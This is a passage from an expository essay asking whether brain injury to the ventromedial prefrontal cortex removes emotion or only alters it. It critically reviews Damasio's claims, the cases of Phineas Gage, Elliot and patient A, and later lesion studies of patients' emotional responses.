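# Emotion and reasoning after brain injury: is damaged emotion the same as no emotion?

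## What counts as emotion, reasoning and their loss

Injury to some parts of the brain can both change a person's emotions and impair their decisions. The best-known cases involve the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, behind the forehead and above the eye sockets. Some people with damage there keep their memory, language and intelligence test scores but go on to lose jobs, savings and marriages. Writers on the mind often cite these cases as proof that reason fails without emotion.

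The main source of that reading is Antonio Damasio's *Descartes' Error* (1994). Damasio, a neurologist who had studied such patients for two decades, argues only that certain aspects of emotion and feeling are indispensable for rationality, but his wording elsewhere is looser. In the introduction he attributes to one patient "a marked alteration of the ability to experience feelings", and two paragraphs later he is discussing "the absence of emotion and feeling". These are different, because someone whose emotions have changed may still have plenty of them, at the wrong strength or the wrong moment.

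When a brain injury changes a person's emotions and their decisions get worse, the injury may have removed emotion or only made it faulty. If the emotion is faulty, the case shows that faulty emotion leads to bad decisions, which even a strong critic of emotion would accept. The case would show how people reason without emotion only if the emotion were truly absent.

### The parts of an emotion

An emotion is a response to something that matters to the person. Philosophers usually distinguish its parts with an example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) uses a hiker who meets a grizzly bear, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses a woman who finds spoiled food in her fridge. Both entries list an evaluation, a bodily change, a feeling, an expression, an urge to act and a shift of attention.

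A woman opens a letter from her bank and reads that she has missed two mortgage payments. She sees this as a threat to her home (appraisal). Her heart speeds up and her palms sweat (bodily change), her face tightens (expression), she wants to ring the bank at once (urge to act), and she is conscious of being afraid (feeling). Regulation is what lets her calm down enough to make a civil phone call. Neither encyclopedia lists it, since it works on the other parts, but brain injuries often disrupt it, so it belongs on the list here.

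Any of these parts could fail while the others still worked. If only appraisal failed, she would understand the figures perfectly but not take them as bad news for her. If only the urge failed, she would worry all week and never pick up the phone. There is clinical evidence for the other parts, but its quality is mixed.

People can lose many automatic bodily responses and still do normally on most tests of emotion and social understanding. In pure autonomic failure, a disease that begins in middle age, people lose the nerves that drive responses such as a racing heart. *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* (2004) compared such patients with healthy people and found them normal at recognising emotional faces and on tests of social understanding. They did worse only on a test of attributing emotions. This is a problem for William James's 1884 claim that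 an emotion is simply the feeling of bodily changes as they occur. *Differential Hemispheric Lateralization of Emotions and Related Display Behaviors* recounts that the physiologists Walter Cannon and Philip Bard had already rejected this view in the early twentieth century, partly because patients still reported emotions after surgeons had cut the nerves that carry many of these responses.

The same review describes the reverse case. When surgeons stimulated the hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain that helps control hormones and automatic functions, awake patients showed marked bodily changes but reported no emotion.

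Parkinson's disease impairs facial expression because it slows movement, including that of the face. *Social Symptoms of Parkinson's Disease* describes an experiment in which Simons and colleagues gave participants a surprise gift. Among the people with Parkinson's, 73% smiled, compared with 84% of the healthy group. Only 36% of the patients smiled in a way that wrinkled the corners of their eyes. The review holds that patients with this "masked" face feel as much as before. That is probably too simple, because *Beyond shallow feelings of complex affect* reports that the disease can disturb every component of emotion, including bodily responses.

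Failed regulation can also cause too much emotional display. People with pseudobulbar affect, which can follow a stroke or accompany multiple sclerosis, have brief fits of laughing or crying that they cannot control. *Pseudobulbar Affect* classes the condition as a disorder of emotional expression rather than emotional experience, and notes that doctors mistake it for depression.

Theorists disagree about whether feeling, evaluation or motivation is the essential part of emotion. Saying that a patient "has no emotion" may therefore mean only that she lacks the part that some theorists consider essential, or the part that a particular laboratory can measure.

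### Damasio's two distinctions

Damasio uses the words more narrowly than most people. In *Descartes' Error*, an emotion is a mental evaluation together with the changes it sets off in the body and brain. A feeling is the person's experience of those changes along with the thought or image that started them. When the woman's heart races, she has the emotion; when she senses her racing heart along with the thought of losing the house, she has the feeling. Damasio describes the same order in an interview with Manuela Lenzen, published as *Feeling Our Emotions*, saying that the body reacts automatically and that fear as we know it comes only once we are aware of the reaction. He acknowledges in a footnote in the book that these definitions are "not orthodox". Most writers count feeling as one part of emotion, and that wider usage is safer when comparing studies. But Damasio's distinction is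 useful because a patient could lose feelings and keep a good deal of emotion.

The other distinction is between primary and secondary emotions. Primary emotions are innate. Certain features, such as great size, a wide wingspan or a growl, set off a bodily reaction before the person or animal has worked out what the thing is. Damasio's example is a chick that hides its head when a wide-winged object passes over at a certain speed, though it doesn't know what an eagle is. The amygdala, a small cluster of cells in each temporal lobe, does most of the triggering.

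Secondary emotions are learned, and the bank letter illustrates how Damasio thinks they work. The woman considers the news and pictures what may follow. Without her noticing, networks in her prefrontal cortex respond to those images, drawing on past experience of which emotions went with similar situations. Signals pass from there to the amygdala and the anterior cingulate cortex, which trigger changes in the heart, gut, muscles and hormones, and the release of chemical messengers that alter the pace and style of thought. Secondary emotions therefore need the machinery of primary ones, but not the other way round.

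Damasio's theory predicts that prefrontal damage weakens secondary emotions but spares primary ones, while damage to the amygdala or anterior cingulate weakens both. He expects prefrontal patients to show fear if someone screams behind them or an earthquake shakes the house, and thinks this is why their emotions can look intact at first glance. According to the theory, then, the famous patients have lost only part of their capacity for emotion.

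The boundary between primary and secondary emotions has since moved. In 2005 Antoine Bechara and Damasio wrote of primary and secondary "inducers" instead, as Schneider and Koenigs explain in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (2017). A primary inducer is anything present that triggers emotion automatically, whether the reaction is innate or learned, and a secondary inducer is a thought or a memory. A learned dread at the sight of brown envelopes would have been secondary in 1994 and primary in 2005. What it means to say that a patient "lost secondary emotions" therefore depends on which definition the author used.

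### Four conditions that look alike

Suppose the woman has had a brain injury. She reads the letter, puts it down and makes tea. At least four conditions could explain her behavior, though a visitor might call her emotionless.

Her emotion may be *reduced*, so that she is a little worried where she would once have been frantic. The usual clinical term for this is blunted affect, affect being the general word for emotions, moods and feelings of pleasure or displeasure. Her emotion may be *excessive or badly regulated*, in which case she seems calm now but will soon be shouting at a neighbour about parking. It may be *present but unrecognised*, in which case her heart pounds and she sleeps badly, but she does not connect either with the letter. Or it may be *absent*.

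One person can be in more than one of these conditions. Schneider and Koenigs report that people with vmPFC damage tend to show less guilt, empathy and embarrassment than other people, and more anger, frustration and irritability. In 2010 Koenigs and colleagues proposed a single cause for both changes, a loss of insight into one's own emotional state. On this account, someone who does not reflect on how others will see their actions feels little guilt, and someone who does not notice their temper rising cannot control it. The proposal is unconfirmed, but if it is right, some of what looks like missing emotion is a failure to reflect.

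Absence is by far the hardest of the four to establish. A flat reading on one instrument leaves the other parts of emotion unmeasured, and patients with pure autonomic failure can lose much of their bodily response while much else continues. A patient's own report is also weak evidence if poor insight is among the symptoms. A convincing case would need to show that every part is missing in many kinds of situation, including the scream from behind.

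### Reasoning, choice and conduct

"Reason" also covers several things. Reasoning is working out the options and their consequences. The woman could ring the bank, borrow from her brother, sell the car or do nothing. Choice is settling on one of these, and conduct is acting on the choice, both today and next month when the payment falls due. She could list the options well without settling on one, or decide to ring the bank and never make the call.

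Damasio told Lenzen he was puzzled about what is missing in someone who does very well on an intelligence test but cannot organise their own life. Such tests mainly measure reasoning about problems that an examiner has already set out, while the failures in the life histories are mostly failures of choice and conduct. But we can't assume that reasoning is always spared. Schneider and Koenigs conclude that people with vmPFC damage have trouble both coming up with workable options and choosing among them. If so, some poor decisions may start with a lack of workable options, before emotion can affect the choice.

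### Where the regions are

Of the five regions that come up repeatedly, the vmPFC is the least well defined. In studies of brain damage, the name covers roughly the lower half of the inner wall of the prefrontal cortex, where the two hemispheres face each other, and the inner part of the surface above the eyes. It has no agreed borders, and researchers who scan healthy brains often use the name for a smaller area.

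The amygdala is an almond-shaped structure deep in each temporal lobe, inward from the ear. The insula is an area of cortex hidden at the bottom of the deep groove that separates the temporal lobe from the lobes above. The anterior cingulate cortex is the front part of a long strip on the inner wall of each hemisphere, curving around the bundle of fibres joining the two hemispheres. The brainstem is the stalk that connects the brain to the spinal cord, and it keeps breathing, heartbeat and wakefulness going.

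On Damasio's account, a learned emotion begins with signals that run from the prefrontal cortex to the amygdala and anterior cingulate, then through the brainstem and hypothalamus to the body. Signals about the body's new state return through the brainstem to the insula and neighbouring cortex, which keep a running record of it. Damage at different points on this loop should affect emotion differently, which is one reason to distrust general statements about "emotional brain damage".

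### What a lesion can show

A lesion is an area of damaged or missing brain tissue. In the vmPFC it usually comes from a tumour and the surgery to remove it, a burst aneurysm (a weak, swollen stretch of artery), a stroke or a blow to the head. Schneider and Koenigs describe the problems that each cause creates for research. A slow-growing tumour gives the brain time to compensate. The metal clip that closes an aneurysm can spoil the scan. A blow to the head tears fibres throughout the brain, so the frontal damage may not explain all of the effects.

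Patients with damage limited to one area are rare. The eight studies whose lesion maps the review reproduces had between five and ten vmPFC patients each. Studies that include patients with damage anywhere in the brain and compare them statistically can be much larger; one had 344 people. Small studies can still be useful because the effects of brain damage are often large, as Fellows (2012) points out in *Group Studies in Experimental Neuropsychology*. How patients are selected is a greater concern. Impulsive people may suffer more head injuries, in which case impulsiveness after an injury is weak evidence that the injury caused it. If researchers recruit patients who have both the lesion and the odd behaviour, the two will appear linked because of how the patients were chosen. Emotional and social traits also vary so much among healthy people that a single patient may have been unusual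 before the injury.

Researchers draw conclusions mainly from dissociations, findings that one ability is lost while another is kept. But if one task is harder than the other, patients may fail the hard one and pass the easy one even when both draw on the same ability. Running a household is arguably harder than an intelligence test, so the puzzle that Damasio started from does not by itself prove that two separate abilities are at work. The evidence is better when there is a double dissociation, in which a second group of patients shows the opposite pattern. Careful studies also include patients with damage elsewhere in the brain, to rule out the effects of brain damage in general.

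When all this goes well, a lesion study, unlike brain scanning alone, supports the claim that a region is *necessary* for some ability and not just active during it. Moore, Demeyere and colleagues (2023) give this as the method's advantage in *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research*. Even then, the claim has limits, because patients may recover as other circuits take over, and different brain systems can produce the same behaviour, as Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018) stress in *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*.

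If damage to a brain region impairs an ability, that does not show that the region serves only that ability. In an interview for Web of Stories, the British psychologist Richard Gregory gave the example of a radio. Removing a part may make the radio howl, but the part's function was not to suppress howling. The radio is now a different system, in which every other part works under changed conditions. In the brain, damage to the vmPFC also affects memory, to the point that some patients sincerely report things that never happened.

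Damasio saw flawed reasoning and impaired feeling appear together after a single lesion, and inferred that feeling is part of reasoning. But the two may be separate effects of the same damage. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need people who have lost some part of emotion for a different reason. Patients with pure autonomic failure are one such group, since their damage is in the nerves outside the brain. They did as well as healthy people on a card game that tests decisions under uncertainty, which people with vmPFC damage typically play badly.

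## The case histories: Gage, Elliot and others

The claim that people reason badly without emotion grew out of a handful of case histories that doctors wrote over a century and a half. The patients had frontal lobe damage from a tumour, an operation or, in one famous case, an iron bar. Most had managed their lives well before the injury and badly afterwards, and their doctors usually noticed a change in emotion too. These emotional changes varied a good deal between patients, and none of the case histories describes a complete loss of emotion.

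### Phineas Gage

On 13 September 1848 Phineas Gage, the 25-year-old foreman of a railway gang, was packing gunpowder into a hole in the rock at Cavendish, Vermont, when it exploded. The blast drove his tamping iron, a six-kilogram rod more than a metre long, in through his left cheek and out through the top of his head. He was talking within minutes. He rode to his hotel sitting up in an ox cart and told John Harlow, the doctor who treated him, that he hoped he "was not much hurt". Two weeks later he was close to death from an abscess, and his friends had a coffin ready, but Harlow drained the abscess and Gage recovered.

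Harlow published a short report that year and a fuller one, *Recovery from the Passage of an Iron Bar through the Head*, in 1868. The second report summarised his sickroom notes, which describe a patient with a good memory who was "exceedingly capricious and childish" a month after the accident. The following spring Gage asked for his old job, but his employers refused because his mind had changed so much. Friends said he was "no longer Gage". By Harlow's account, he now swore grossly, which he had not done before, showed his workmates little respect, could not bear advice that went against his wishes, and dropped one plan after another.

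If Harlow's account is accurate, Gage had plenty of emotion but too little control over it. Harlow wrote that Gage had the "animal passions of a strong man" and described him as impatient and, during a fever, depressed and very irritable. Gage's mother told Harlow that her son grew very fond of children, horses and dogs, and even fonder of the tamping iron, which he kept for the rest of his life. The account may not be entirely neutral, because Harlow's diagnosis of a lost balance between intellect and "animal propensities" resembles the language of phrenology, the theory that each mental faculty has its own organ in the brain. Damasio reports that Harlow had helped to organise phrenology lectures six years before the accident.

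Damasio thinks Gage probably had the same emotional defect as his own patients, but he concedes that nobody can be certain from the surviving record. He infers only that Gage lacked embarrassment, because Gage swore and put his injuries on show. The second reason is weak, since Gage seems to have exhibited himself for money. He appeared at Barnum's museum in New York, and Henry Bigelow, the Harvard surgeon who had examined him, later wrote in a letter that he was "quite disposed to do anything of that sort to turn an honest penny". The letter appears in *Psychosocial Adaptation*, a University of Akron web page by the psychologist Malcolm Macmillan, who has spent decades checking the story.

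Macmillan (2008), in *Phineas Gage*, counts only four primary sources, and Harlow's summary of the mental changes is fewer than 200 words long. Later writers have added claims of drunkenness, violence, fits of temper and sexual problems. The psychologist Richard Griggs examined 23 recent textbooks and found distortions or omissions in most of them, according to the British Psychological Society's *What the textbooks don't tell you about Phineas Gage*.

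Damasio's retelling also has problems. He imagines Gage at the end of his life "drinking and brawling" in a rough part of San Francisco, but the family told Harlow that Gage was ploughing on a farm shortly before his first seizure and went home to his mother three days before he died. Damasio quotes the remark that Gage was "always finding something which did not suit him" and applies it to the jobs he took soon after the accident. In Harlow's report the remark describes Gage's last months, after the epileptic seizures that killed him had begun. By moving it back a decade, Damasio makes Gage look unemployable from the start.

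Gage did demanding work for years after his injury. He spent about eighteen months at a livery stable in New Hampshire and then drove stagecoaches in Chile. Harlow wrote that he left for Chile in 1852, but an envelope apparently in Gage's own hand suggests he was still in New England in August 1854, so he drove there for between five and seven years. Macmillan reconstructs the job from an 1860 advertisement. The coach left Valparaíso at four in the morning. The driver loaded the luggage, collected fares, and then drove for thirteen hours on bad roads, with passengers who mostly spoke a language he had not grown up with. Henry Trevitt, a doctor who knew Gage in Valparaíso, said Gage had "no impairment whatever of his mental faculties".

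Gage's job is stronger evidence than Trevitt's remark, because a man as erratic as Gage was in 1849 could hardly have kept a coach running to time. The remark survives only because a professor in Ohio wrote it down, and "mental faculties" may have meant intellect alone. Similar claims had been made since the accident. The first local newspaper report, which Loring and Meador quote, described Gage as "in full possession of his reason" the day after the accident, and Barker (1995), in *Phineas among the phrenologists*, finds that American physicians widely believed him mentally intact until Harlow's second report.

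Macmillan calls this a "social recovery" and suggests that the routine of the job caused it. He compares Gage with a woman who suffered severe damage to the underside of both frontal lobes at 17. She behaved without inhibition for ten years, until a man she lived with wrote out a fixed daily list of tasks. After two years of following it she could look after herself, do the housework and shop, though she was still childish and irritable. The routine may have restored her judgement or only reduced how often she needed it. Either way, the same injury allowed a much better life in one setting than in another, which makes it harder to treat Gage as proof of a permanent loss of reason.

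It isn't clear which part of his brain Gage lost, because no one performed an autopsy. In 1994 Hanna Damasio and colleagues fitted a model brain inside a model of his skull and concluded that the rod had damaged both frontal lobes, including part of the vmPFC. Ten years later Peter Ratiu and Ion-Florin Talos scanned the real skull, found that it must have hinged open as the rod passed through, and concluded, as Harlow had, that only the left frontal lobe was damaged. If they are right, Gage's injury was quite different from those of the patients he is said to resemble.

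### EVR and Elliot

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a man they called EVR, whose case Schneider and Koenigs summarise. EVR had been responsible at home and at work. When he was 35, surgeons removed a brain tumour, and the operation damaged his vmPFC on both sides. He then lost his job because he was unreliable and disorganised, went bankrupt in a foolish business venture, separated from his wife, began a short-lived relationship with an unsuitable partner and ended up living with his parents. He scored normally or better on almost every standard test of language, intelligence, attention and planning. Eslinger and Damasio used the term *acquired sociopathy* for this pattern of irresponsible social conduct that begins after frontal damage in someone who still knows the social rules.

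Elliot, the central patient in *Descartes' Error*, is almost certainly EVR. Damasio explains in a note that he uses pseudonyms and leaves out identifying details, so the identification depends on matching the two accounts. Both men were in their thirties, lost frontal tissue to a tumour, went bankrupt and had a brief second marriage that others disapproved of. Eslinger, then Damasio's student, helped to test Elliot. For some of Elliot's results, Damasio cites a 1991 paper about a patient with "acquired sociopathy", the term coined for EVR. The accounts differ in one detail, as Elliot was in the care of a brother or sister when Damasio met him, but he could easily have lived with different relatives at different times. EVR and Elliot should therefore be counted as one case.

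Elliot's tumour was a meningioma, a usually benign growth from the membranes around the brain. By the time doctors found it, it was the size of a small orange and was pressing both frontal lobes upward. He had already begun to lose his sense of responsibility, and colleagues were correcting or finishing his work. The surgeons had to remove the damaged frontal tissue along with the tumour. The loss was greater on the right, where it included the white matter, the nerve fibres beneath the cortex. Elliot's brain damage therefore included the vmPFC but extended well beyond it.

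After the operation Elliot needed prompting to get up and go to work. At the office he might start sorting a client's documents and spend the whole day reading one of them, or take an afternoon to decide whether to sort them by date, size or relevance. He did each small task intelligently but lost sight of its purpose. His employer eventually dismissed him, as did later ones. He began collecting junk and tried house-building and investment management. Against his friends' advice he went into business with a disreputable partner and lost all his savings. His first marriage ended in divorce, as did a brief second one. The authorities refused him disability payments because several professionals had found nothing wrong with his mind, and he got them back only after Damasio explained that his failures had a neurological cause.

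Damasio expected to find some subtle intellectual defect in Elliot but couldn't. Elliot had a superior IQ and a good memory. He did well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the examiner changes the sorting rule without warning and people with frontal damage often keep using the old one. He made sensible estimates when asked questions such as how many giraffes there are in New York City. His profile on a standard personality inventory was normal. Damasio then examined Elliot's emotions before giving him tests of social problem-solving, on which he also did well.

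### What Damasio saw in Elliot

At first Damasio noticed nothing odd about Elliot, who was charming and emotionally contained, as many successful people are, with an ironic smile and a quiet sense of humour. Damasio changed his mind when he heard Elliot describe the ruin of his own life as if he were a spectator. In Damasio's view, Elliot had no turmoil to hold back, and Damasio felt that he himself suffered more from the stories than Elliot did.

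Damasio writes that in many hours of conversation he never saw "a tinge of emotion" in Elliot, who was neither sad nor impatient, even when the questions became repetitive. This describes only one kind of occasion, a calm talk with a doctor about past events, which gives a person little to be frightened or delighted by. But Damasio adds that Elliot behaved much the same at home, where he tended not to show anger. When he occasionally did, the outburst was swift, and he was soon calm again without bearing a grudge.

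Elliot himself later reported a change in his feelings. Damasio's colleague Daniel Tranel had been showing people disturbing pictures, such as burning houses, gory accidents and people about to drown, while recording their bodily responses. After one session Elliot remarked, without being asked, that since his illness, subjects that had once stirred him strongly caused no reaction, good or bad. Damasio summed up his predicament as "to know but not to feel".

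This remark is the best evidence in the book that something had gone missing in Elliot. He could compare his present self with his past one, and he was describing a loss of feeling, which an observer can't see directly. The evidence is still limited, because he was speaking about subjects that used to move him, just after looking at photographs, and this kind of damage commonly impairs insight into one's own emotions. Damasio then asks readers to imagine never again enjoying a favourite painting or piece of music, but he does not report that Elliot had lost those particular pleasures.

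Elliot's conduct also suggests that he still wanted things. He abandoned his work for whatever he found more "captivating" (Damasio's word) at that moment, threw himself into one business after another, and remarried. He lost his savings through misplaced enthusiasm, which would be unlikely in a man with no emotion, since attraction and the urge to act are parts of emotion. His behavior could still have come from habit or idle impulse.

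One outburst of anger is enough to prove that Elliot had some emotions, however many calm hours Damasio spent with him. At the end of the chapter, Damasio accordingly concludes only that Elliot had "a reduction in emotional reactivity and feeling".

### Patient A and others

Damasio looked for the same combination in older reports. The closest match is "patient A", a 39-year-old New York stockbroker whom the neurologist Richard Brickner studied in the early 1930s. He too had a meningioma. To remove it, the surgeon Walter Dandy took out far more brain than Elliot lost, including nearly everything in front of the language areas on the left and the movement areas on the right. The patient could still do sums and play checkers well, and his memory and orientation in time and place were normal. He never went back to work, though he was always planning to.

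Patient A had been modest and considerate before he lost most of the frontal cortex on both sides. Afterwards he boasted about his professional and sexual prowess, though he had no job and had stopped having sex, and he made cruel remarks about his wife. Damasio describes his affect as "shallow", with no sign of sadness or embarrassment about what had happened to him. Yet a little emotion remained, most of it unpleasant for other people. He had occasional short bursts of emotion, and he could be verbally abusive when frustrated.

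In 1948, Spafford Ackerly and Arthur Benton described a patient whose brain had been damaged around the time of birth. At 19 he had a hollow cavity where most of the left frontal lobe should have been, and no right frontal lobe at all. He was docile and oddly polite, never kept a job and was neither happy nor sad for long. Any change to his routine could make him lose his temper. Unlike Gage and Elliot, he had never lived a normal adult life, so his case shows what can happen when someone grows up without most of their frontal lobes, rather than when an adult loses part of them.

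Surgeons also damaged the frontal lobes on purpose. As a trainee, Damasio met a man with facial nerve pain so severe that he sat crouched and almost motionless for fear of setting it off. The neurosurgeon Almeida Lima cut some of the connections in his frontal lobes. Two days later the man was cheerfully playing cards, and told Damasio and Lima, "Oh, the pains are the same, but I feel fine now". He no longer felt distress about the pain but still enjoyed the game, so he was neither emotionally normal nor emotionless.

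In 1975 Dietrich Blumer and Frank Benson described several people with damage to the lower frontal lobes who had become apathetic, irritable and disinhibited, though their intelligence had changed little or not at all. They called the condition "pseudopsychopathy" because it reminded them of the callousness and shallow feeling of psychopaths. Gage would fit this description better than he fits the description of Elliot.

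### Which emotions survive

Four chapters after telling Elliot's story, Damasio concludes that patients with prefrontal damage have lost secondary emotions but "can have primary emotions". As he describes it, even the loss of secondary emotion is partial, because it concerns the images that "certain categories" of situation bring to mind.

The histories fit this verdict loosely. Elliot was unmoved when he thought about his divorces and bankruptcies, as the theory predicts. The rages of patient A and the Ackerly and Benton patient look like reactions to something frustrating in front of them. But Damasio does not describe anyone startling or threatening Elliot to test his reaction, and he gives no example to support his claim that such patients would be afraid if someone screamed behind them. The photographs are also hard to classify, because the viewer sees the picture of a mutilated body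 but has to think about the accident it records. Damasio's division into primary and secondary emotion is a reasonable reading of the cases, but the cases alone don't establish it.

"He felt nothing" overstates what Damasio reported about Elliot. Damasio wrote that Elliot seldom showed emotion, had rare flashes of anger, and said that subjects that used to move him no longer did. Damasio's own wording invites the overstatement, and not only in his introduction. In the chapter after Elliot's, he proposes in italics that "reduction in emotion" may be an important source of irrational behaviour, but in the next sentence he refers to "absent emotion". His patients' cases support only the claim about reduced emotion.

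### From a pattern to a cause

One well-documented patient can refute a general rule, and Elliot shows that a man can have a superior IQ, a sound memory and a knowledge of social conventions and still be unable to run his own life. Together, the histories also make a good case that other patients have had the same condition, because doctors in different decades, with different theories, described the same combination of intact test scores, ruined lives and altered emotion. Damasio adds that he had found both poor decisions and flat emotion in all twelve patients he had studied with damage like Elliot's, but he gives no individual scores at that point and doesn't explain how the twelve came to him. If doctors referred them because they resembled Elliot, the perfect agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

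It is much harder to say why the two problems occur together. Damasio suspected that Elliot's coldness stopped him from giving different options different values, so every choice looked equally good. He also considered that the coldness might have made Elliot's thoughts too unstable to hold in mind long enough to make a decision. In both explanations, the emotional change came first. But poor foresight might instead explain the calm, because a man who cannot picture the consequences of a bankruptcy has less to be upset about. The two problems may also be separate effects of the same damage.

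Researchers cannot decide between these explanations from Elliot's biography, because the tumour and the operation changed his emotions and his choices at about the same time. They need to measure emotion and choice separately, in groups of patients selected for the location of their brain damage, not for the state of their lives.

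## What patients with ventromedial damage still feel

Since 1990, researchers have measured emotion directly in groups of people with vmPFC damage. They recorded sweating, heartbeat and brain activity, asked the patients about their feelings, and asked relatives what had changed. None of these groups lacked emotion. Their responses were weak on some measures, normal on others, and sometimes stronger than those of healthy people.

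### Sweating at pictures and noises

Emotional arousal makes the palms sweat a little, and damp skin conducts electricity better than dry skin. Researchers use this to record the skin conductance response (SCR), a brief rise in sweating on the hand. An SCR shows that something has aroused a person, but not whether she is frightened or delighted, or whether she is conscious of feeling anything.

Damasio, Tranel and Damasio (1990), in *Individuals with sociopathic behavior caused by frontal damage fail to respond autonomically*, found that people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex had abnormal bodily responses to socially meaningful stimuli. According to Schneider and Koenigs's review, the stimuli were emotionally charged pictures. The patients' skin conductance responses were weaker than those of healthy people and of patients with brain damage elsewhere.

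But a loud noise produced normal sweat responses. The patients' nerves and sweat glands therefore worked, and the weak response to the pictures must have come from how the brain links a picture's meaning to the body. The result also gives some support to Damasio's claim about the scream from behind, though sweat alone can't show that the patients felt fear.

The title describes the patients as people with "sociopathic behavior", so people with the same lesion and ordinary conduct might respond differently.

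According to Schneider and Koenigs, other laboratories found that people with vmPFC damage also have weak SCRs while they wait for a startling sound and while they listen to emotional music. Their weak SCRs before risky choices in a card game became central to Damasio's theory of decision-making.

### Patients' accounts of how they have changed

In 1996 Hornak, Rolls and colleagues asked patients what they felt, and Schneider and Koenigs report that the patients described sharp decreases in negative emotions. But those patients had large and varied injuries. For *Changes in emotion after circumscribed surgical lesions* (2003), Hornak, Bramham and colleagues instead studied 35 people whose surgeons had removed a limited part of the prefrontal cortex, usually to treat epilepsy or a tumour.

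A researcher asked each patient in private whether their sadness, anger, fear, happiness and disgust had changed in strength or frequency since the operation. A small change scored 0.5, a change 1 and a big change 1.5. The total did not distinguish increases from decreases, so a patient who had become much angrier would score the same as one who had almost stopped being angry.

Twenty-seven patients reported whether their emotions had changed after brain surgery. Eight of them had damage only in prefrontal areas that the researchers did not expect to matter for emotion, and five of these eight reported no change. Having brain surgery therefore does not by itself explain the changes that other patients described. All four patients with damage to the orbital cortex (the surface above the eyes) on both sides reported a clear change. One described only decreases in emotion, one described only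 increases, and the other two said that some emotions had become stronger and others weaker.

Damage on one side of the brain was enough to cause large emotional changes if it included the lower front part of the anterior cingulate, which overlaps with the vmPFC, or the inner frontal cortex just above it. The ten patients with such damage reported increases in emotion about twice as often as decreases. Seven became more sensitive to sad events. Many cried more easily, and several overreacted to sad films. One man took much more pleasure in nature and music and appreciated his friends more. A woman had bouts of excitement that could "swing quickly into sadness".

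These people changed in nearly the opposite way from Elliot, who complained that subjects that once moved him no longer did. Anatomy may explain part of the difference, since all ten had damage on only one side of the brain and Elliot had lost tissue on both. But the four patients with damage on both sides also differed from one another. The total score doesn't show whether feelings grew stronger or weaker, so a reader who sees only that these groups had "significant changes in subjective emotional state" could easily take that to mean emotional loss.

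### What relatives notice

People who live with a patient can compare her with the person they knew before. Barrash, Tranel and Anderson (2000), in *Acquired Personality Disturbances Associated With Bilateral Damage to the Ventromedial Prefrontal Region*, asked such people to rate how disturbed each of 30 characteristics was and how much it had changed. The seven patients with vmPFC damage on both sides had higher rates of blunted emotional experience, low expressiveness and apathy (a loss of self-started activity) than 36 people with damage outside the prefrontal cortex. They also had higher rates of irritability, poor tolerance of frustration and lability (rapid mood swings).

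Blunting and irritability therefore occur in the same small group, and probably in some of the same people. A family could truthfully describe such a person as both cold and bad-tempered. Patient A, the stockbroker, showed the same mixture.

Hornak and colleagues gave a separate questionnaire to patients' relatives or close friends. They thought that patients with orbital damage on both sides were less likely to notice that others were sad, less likely to comfort them, less close to their families and more impatient. But they did not describe the patients as aggressive or argumentative, and they thought that the patients expressed emotion appropriately in public. The statistical test on the overall score is weak evidence because the researchers analysed only the 12 of 30 questions on which this group already differed most from the comparison patients, so a difference was almost certain.

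Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, tested whether people with vmPFC damage avoid other people's feelings when they have the choice. Thirteen such patients, 13 comparison patients and 16 healthy people viewed photographs of child refugees. Before each photograph, they chose whether to concentrate on the child's feelings or outward appearance. The researchers expected the vmPFC patients to avoid feelings, but these patients chose them on 47% of rounds, compared with 44% for comparison patients and 37% for healthy people.

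In a second task, participants chose between judging another person's reaction to a picture and judging their own. All three groups chose the other person on about a third of rounds. The task measured willingness to attend to another person's feelings, not whether participants shared them. Scheffer and colleagues also caution that patients may behave differently outside the laboratory. Even so, the results count against the idea that these patients are simply indifferent to what others feel.

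### Films and moods in the laboratory

Gillihan, Xia and colleagues (2010), in *Contrasting roles for lateral and ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, compared people's descriptions of their general disposition, which cover months or years, with their feelings at a particular moment. According to Schneider and Koenigs, the vmPFC patients reported normal feelings when the researchers induced different moods in the laboratory, but more negative emotion than other people when describing their general disposition. Both findings conflict with the sharp decreases in the 1996 study.

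In *Emotional reactivity following surgery to the prefrontal cortex*, Jenkins, Andrewes and colleagues measured feeling, expression and bodily response in the same session. They showed 16 film clips to 27 people who had had prefrontal surgery in the past year and 26 people who had had spinal surgery. The clips were amusing, happy, sad, frightening, disgusting or likely to cause anger, and a few were neutral. After each clip, the viewers rated how strongly they felt each emotion. Electrodes recorded their heart activity, and five judges later rated their facial expressions on video without knowing which group each viewer belonged to.

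The five people with vmPFC damage, whom the researchers had expected to feel less, reported more negative emotion than the spinal patients after the unpleasant clips. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for attention and reading scores and for the size of the lesions, which were roughly five times larger in this group than in the other brain surgery groups. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that vmPFC damage intensifies unpleasant feelings. But the researchers found no sign of blunting either, and the judges saw no significant lack of negative expression on the patients' faces.

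Seven other patients had damage to the orbital cortex alone, and any single measure of their emotions would have been misleading. They rated their feelings during the films much as the spinal patients did, which would suggest that nothing was wrong. But their hearts beat more slowly, at about 70 beats a minute against nearly 74 after correction for resting rates, which would suggest blunted emotion. The judges also saw somewhat less happiness and amusement on their faces, though the difference from the spinal patients narrowly missed statistical significance. The seven also reported more emotional change since their operations than the spinal patients did.

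### The dispute over regret

Regret requires comparing what happened with what would have happened after a different choice, so it is a good test of whether emotions that depend on thought survive vmPFC damage. In an experiment that Schneider and Koenigs describe, Camille and colleagues (2004) had people choose between two gambles and then showed them how both turned out. When the rejected gamble did better, people with vmPFC damage reported less regret than other participants and had weaker skin conductance responses.

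In *What might have been?*, Levens, Larsen and colleagues (2013) ran a similar game and got a different result. They tested seven people with vmPFC damage on both sides, six with damage to the lateral orbital cortex (the part of the brain's surface above the eyes that lies further from the midline), five comparison patients and 26 healthy people. On each of 84 rounds, players chose between two gambles, saw the results of both and rated their feelings from −50 (extremely unhappy) to 50 (extremely happy).

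The researchers did not ask anyone about regret by name. They estimated it with an equation that predicts each rating:

rating = constant + *a* × money won or lost + *b* × disappointment + *c* × regret

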